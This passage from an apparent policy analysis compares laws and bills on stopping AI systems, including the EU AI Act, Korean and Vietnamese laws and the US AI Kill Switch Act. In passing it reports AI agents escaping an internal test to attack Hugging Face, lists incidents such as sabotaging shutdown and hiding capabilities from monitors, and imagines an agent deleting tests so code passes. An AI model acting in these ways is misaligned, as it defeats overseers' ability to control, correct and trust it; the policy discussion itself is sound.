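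Article 26(5) requires an organisation that deploys the system to suspend its use if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider and the authorities.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts.

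Even then, the provider will have to decide much. Perez complains that the law doesn't specify when the overseer may stop the system, what counts as a safe state, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time. A hiring program is probably in a safe state as soon as it stops ranking people. Software that balances an electricity grid may not be safe as soon as it stops, and its provider would have to work out a shutdown sequence, as the designers of a chemical plant do. Article 14 also sets no time limit for stopping the system.

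No public authority may press the stop button or order anyone to press it. If a high-risk system breaks the rules, the national regulator can instead order its provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, and a recall can include disabling systems already in use. Suppose 30 councils use the same program to assess benefit claims, and one discovers that it wrongly rejects disabled applicants. That council must suspend the program and report the fault. The other 29 may keep using it until they have their own reason to suspect a fault or the regulator's order takes effect, which could be three weeks after the regulator issues it.

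Under a separate power, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order wouldn't affect copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. Providers that sign a voluntary code of practice also promise to withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable by standards they set themselves. The code lists losing the ability to shut a model down among those risks.

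Many AI agents fall outside Article 14. Paying a wholesaler's suppliers, for example, isn't one of the listed uses, so the Act doesn't require an agent that does this to have a stop button.

### Korea's emergency shutdown and the other binding laws

Since 2020, Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has allowed the head of any central government agency to require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". They must comply unless they have good cause not to.

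But the science minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, so an agency could order a company to use one that it hasn't built. The company would presumably claim good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no dedicated body is responsible for it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, doesn't close this gap, but it funds research into how the emergency shutdown might work.

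Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

| Law | Duty to build a stop | Duty to stop | Power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Deployers must suspend a system that may be dangerous | Regulators can order a system or model off the market |
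| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Recommended only | On an agency's request | Any central agency, to prevent imminent harm to people |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | No | On the minister's order | The minister can order a company to end a violation, after an investigation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | No | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | State agencies can require suspension or recall |
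| China, generative AI rules of 2023 | No | Providers must stop generating illegal content | Regulators can suspend a service |
| China, rules of 2026 on human-like AI | No general duty | Providers must limit or stop a service if they discover a major security threat | Regulators can order a service stopped |
| California, AI Transparency Act | No | Developers must revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI output | None specific to stopping |

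Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mostly allow a service or a customer to be cut off. For the public, losing the service is much the same as a shutdown, but the company can still run the model internally. OpenAI was running its agents internally when they broke into Hugging Face.

The proportion of seven in forty depends on what Perez chose to count. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and without them the proportion rises from 18% to 26%. He also left out general laws that can be used to stop AI, such as the export controls that the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026 and the EU's kill functionality rule for trading firms. The survey therefore supports his claim that AI laws contain little about stopping AI systems, but it does not show that governments have no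 means of stopping them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress has not passed a law on stopping AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would both require a means of stopping them and let the government order its use. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on July 23. Lieu's office has published a text dated July 13.

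Under that text, the bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product built on one, offers it to others online, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the dollar figures could change.

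The department would also have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to be able to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), also says that companies would have to be able to "throttle" their systems, or slow them down. Under the bill's text, the department must consider slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities and moving customers to a backup when it writes the rules, but it need not require any of these measures. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

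The government could order a stop only after a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
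- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary of homeland security would decide whether an incident had occurred, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the order and officials would get no direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model weights and operating records, tell users where feasible, and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would then check.

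After receiving an order, the company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary then has five days to reply. If the secretary doesn't reply in that time, the request fails. The service stays off throughout. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill doesn't say when an order expires or what the company must show before it can restart the system.

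Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. The larger fine would be about 14 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its system. But a company that earns $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day, so it would lose less by paying the fine than by shutting down. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, so the company might not have that choice.

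The text doesn't explicitly require companies to test their switches regularly, so a switch could fail unnoticed, as a chemical plant's shutdown valve can. Also, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency might therefore escape a fine by repairing it three weeks later.

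The bill also probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began during an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Officials could argue that the testing exemption stopped applying once the agents left their test environment. The model's unreleased status is a bigger obstacle, because the bill covers technology that a company already offers to others and earns money from.

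On November 26 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027. If Congress doesn't, he will have to introduce it again.

### Other proposals in the United States and Britain

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler requirement in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause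 further delay. Because one objection was enough to block the request, the outcome doesn't show how the Senate would have voted on the bill.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is about finding and controlling AI agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced it on September 9 but had not formally introduced it a week later, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Such records could have shortened the four days between when Hugging Face disclosed the attack and when OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, though guidelines don't force anyone to keep them.

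The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could therefore act before any harm occurred, and against a model still in development, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires the government to wait for an incident.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't include a duty to build an off switch, but it might cover a state rule requiring outside auditors to test one. In November, Trahan's office circulated a summary of a version that would keep stricter state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing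 in November and a floor vote in December on a package that might include the bill.

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required a "full shutdown" capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but does not require a shutdown capability.

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to reconsider the idea of an AI kill switch. The order doesn't itself require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). On September 23, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduced the outside experts involved. They and the agencies had until November 16 to recommend changes to state law. Jefferson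 Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom has raised the possibility of a special legislative session to consider the recommendations.

The order goes further than the federal bill on testing. According to La Nación's *Gavin Newsom avanza con una ley que busca “Apagar la IA”* (2026), the experts were to consider having an independent organisation continually verify that each switch works. Oregon's governor ordered new safeguards for the AI that the state buys and asked officials to consider a kill switch for certain systems.

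In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones have proposed amendments to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that deal with stopping AI. The bill suits these amendments because it would bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers give those centres directions when national security is at risk.

### Whether governments should be able to order a stop

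Lieu's best argument for a federal power is that the government has already stopped AI models without a law written for that purpose. Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that he cited Anthropic's case, where the Commerce Department had to rely on export law. The same month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request under voluntary agreements, though it objected. With a statute, companies would at least know who can stop them, on what grounds and how to appeal.

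The bill would achieve this only in part. The bypass of Anthropic's safeguards doesn't clearly match any of the four kinds of incident, because nobody had shown that it caused harm, so officials would have had difficulty issuing the same order under the bill. They could still have used export law, because the bill doesn't rule out other legal routes.

Anthropic accepted at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The bill's list of incidents and its right to judicial review partly meet that standard. But the secretary would explain the order in a report to Congress and would not have to publish it, and the bill exempts companies' confidential information from disclosure laws, so outsiders might be no better able to judge an order than they were in June.

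Moran argues that AI will and should keep advancing, but that people must keep the ability to control what they have built. Requiring companies to maintain a way to stop their AI systems supports this even if the government never orders a stop, because a company that notices a danger can use its own switch at once. A federal order would take longer because three senior officials have to confer first.

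Supporters can also point to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Euro.cz's *Spojené státy chtějí „vypínač“ pro nebezpečnou umělou inteligenci* quotes him as saying that the AI industry has an accelerator but no brake, though he said this in an earlier BBC interview and wasn't endorsing the bill. If he meant the pace of development, the bill wouldn't slow it, because it covers systems in commercial use and doesn't require a way to halt the training of new ones. Lieu doesn't intend the bill to slow development. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, he and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, both reject a slowdown and support a kill switch.

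In September President Trump dismissed the warnings behind these bills, calling the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax", and suggested that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The bill's ordinary costs seem far too small to bankrupt a large company, since most large companies already have ways to close accounts and stop servers. An emergency order with no end date is a more serious threat, especially to a company with only one main product. In June Trump's own administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable, so it evidently accepts that a government may sometimes stop an AI service, but it has not accepted a law that would define when.

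Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because an open-ended mandate could reach AI throughout the economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't require doctors to do this, because of the $500 million revenue threshold. It might require a large software company that sold such a program to hospitals to include a switch, if the company had built the program on one of the most expensive models. That seems reasonable for a product many patients depend on, provided the hospitals have a fallback.

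Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thinks a government is more likely to misuse the power than to stop an emergency with it. The definition of loss of control gives some support to his worry, which appears in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to make a failing program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. A hostile official could call this a covered incident because nobody intended that goal, even though nobody was harmed. The requirement of a proportionate response should prevent a full shutdown here, but a company that disagreed with an order would have to obey it before challenging it. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring actual or likely serious harm in every case, and by making each order lapse after a few days unless a court renewed it.

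Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. This is plausible because testing is not compulsory, so a company could satisfy an inspector with a switch it had never tried under realistic conditions. California's proposed independent checks would address this better than dropping the duty.

*Reason* is less convincing when it calls the bill a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The published text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The incident drew attention to the bill, but drafting had begun earlier.

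### Stopping at more than one point

All these American bills rely heavily on the company that develops or operates the model. Perez argues that this approach is too narrow for AI agents, because several parties control different parts of them. He proposes a duty to maintain a stop at each place where somebody can halt an agent. In the wholesaler's case, those places would include the model, the harness and the agent's access to the bank.

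He would also give authorities an emergency power over infrastructure, which could cover cloud companies and data centres. Officials could use it to stop a downloaded model running on rented servers, even if the model's developer could not. Shutting down a whole data centre would harm more bystanders than closing one customer's account, but officials would first have to know which account to close.

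Perez would give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop an AI system. This would address a weakness in the AI Kill Switch Act, which gives companies 15 days to report an incident. The secretary can demand documents sooner, but only if officials already suspect that something has happened.

In his remaining proposals, Perez assumes that a stop will sometimes fail. He calls for backups that don't depend on AI, so that a hospital, for example, could continue to treat patients while engineers tried to regain control. None of the seven binding laws fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what records they must keep or when they may restart the system. Anthropic restored its two models in stages, but no AI law required that sequence or set the test for it.
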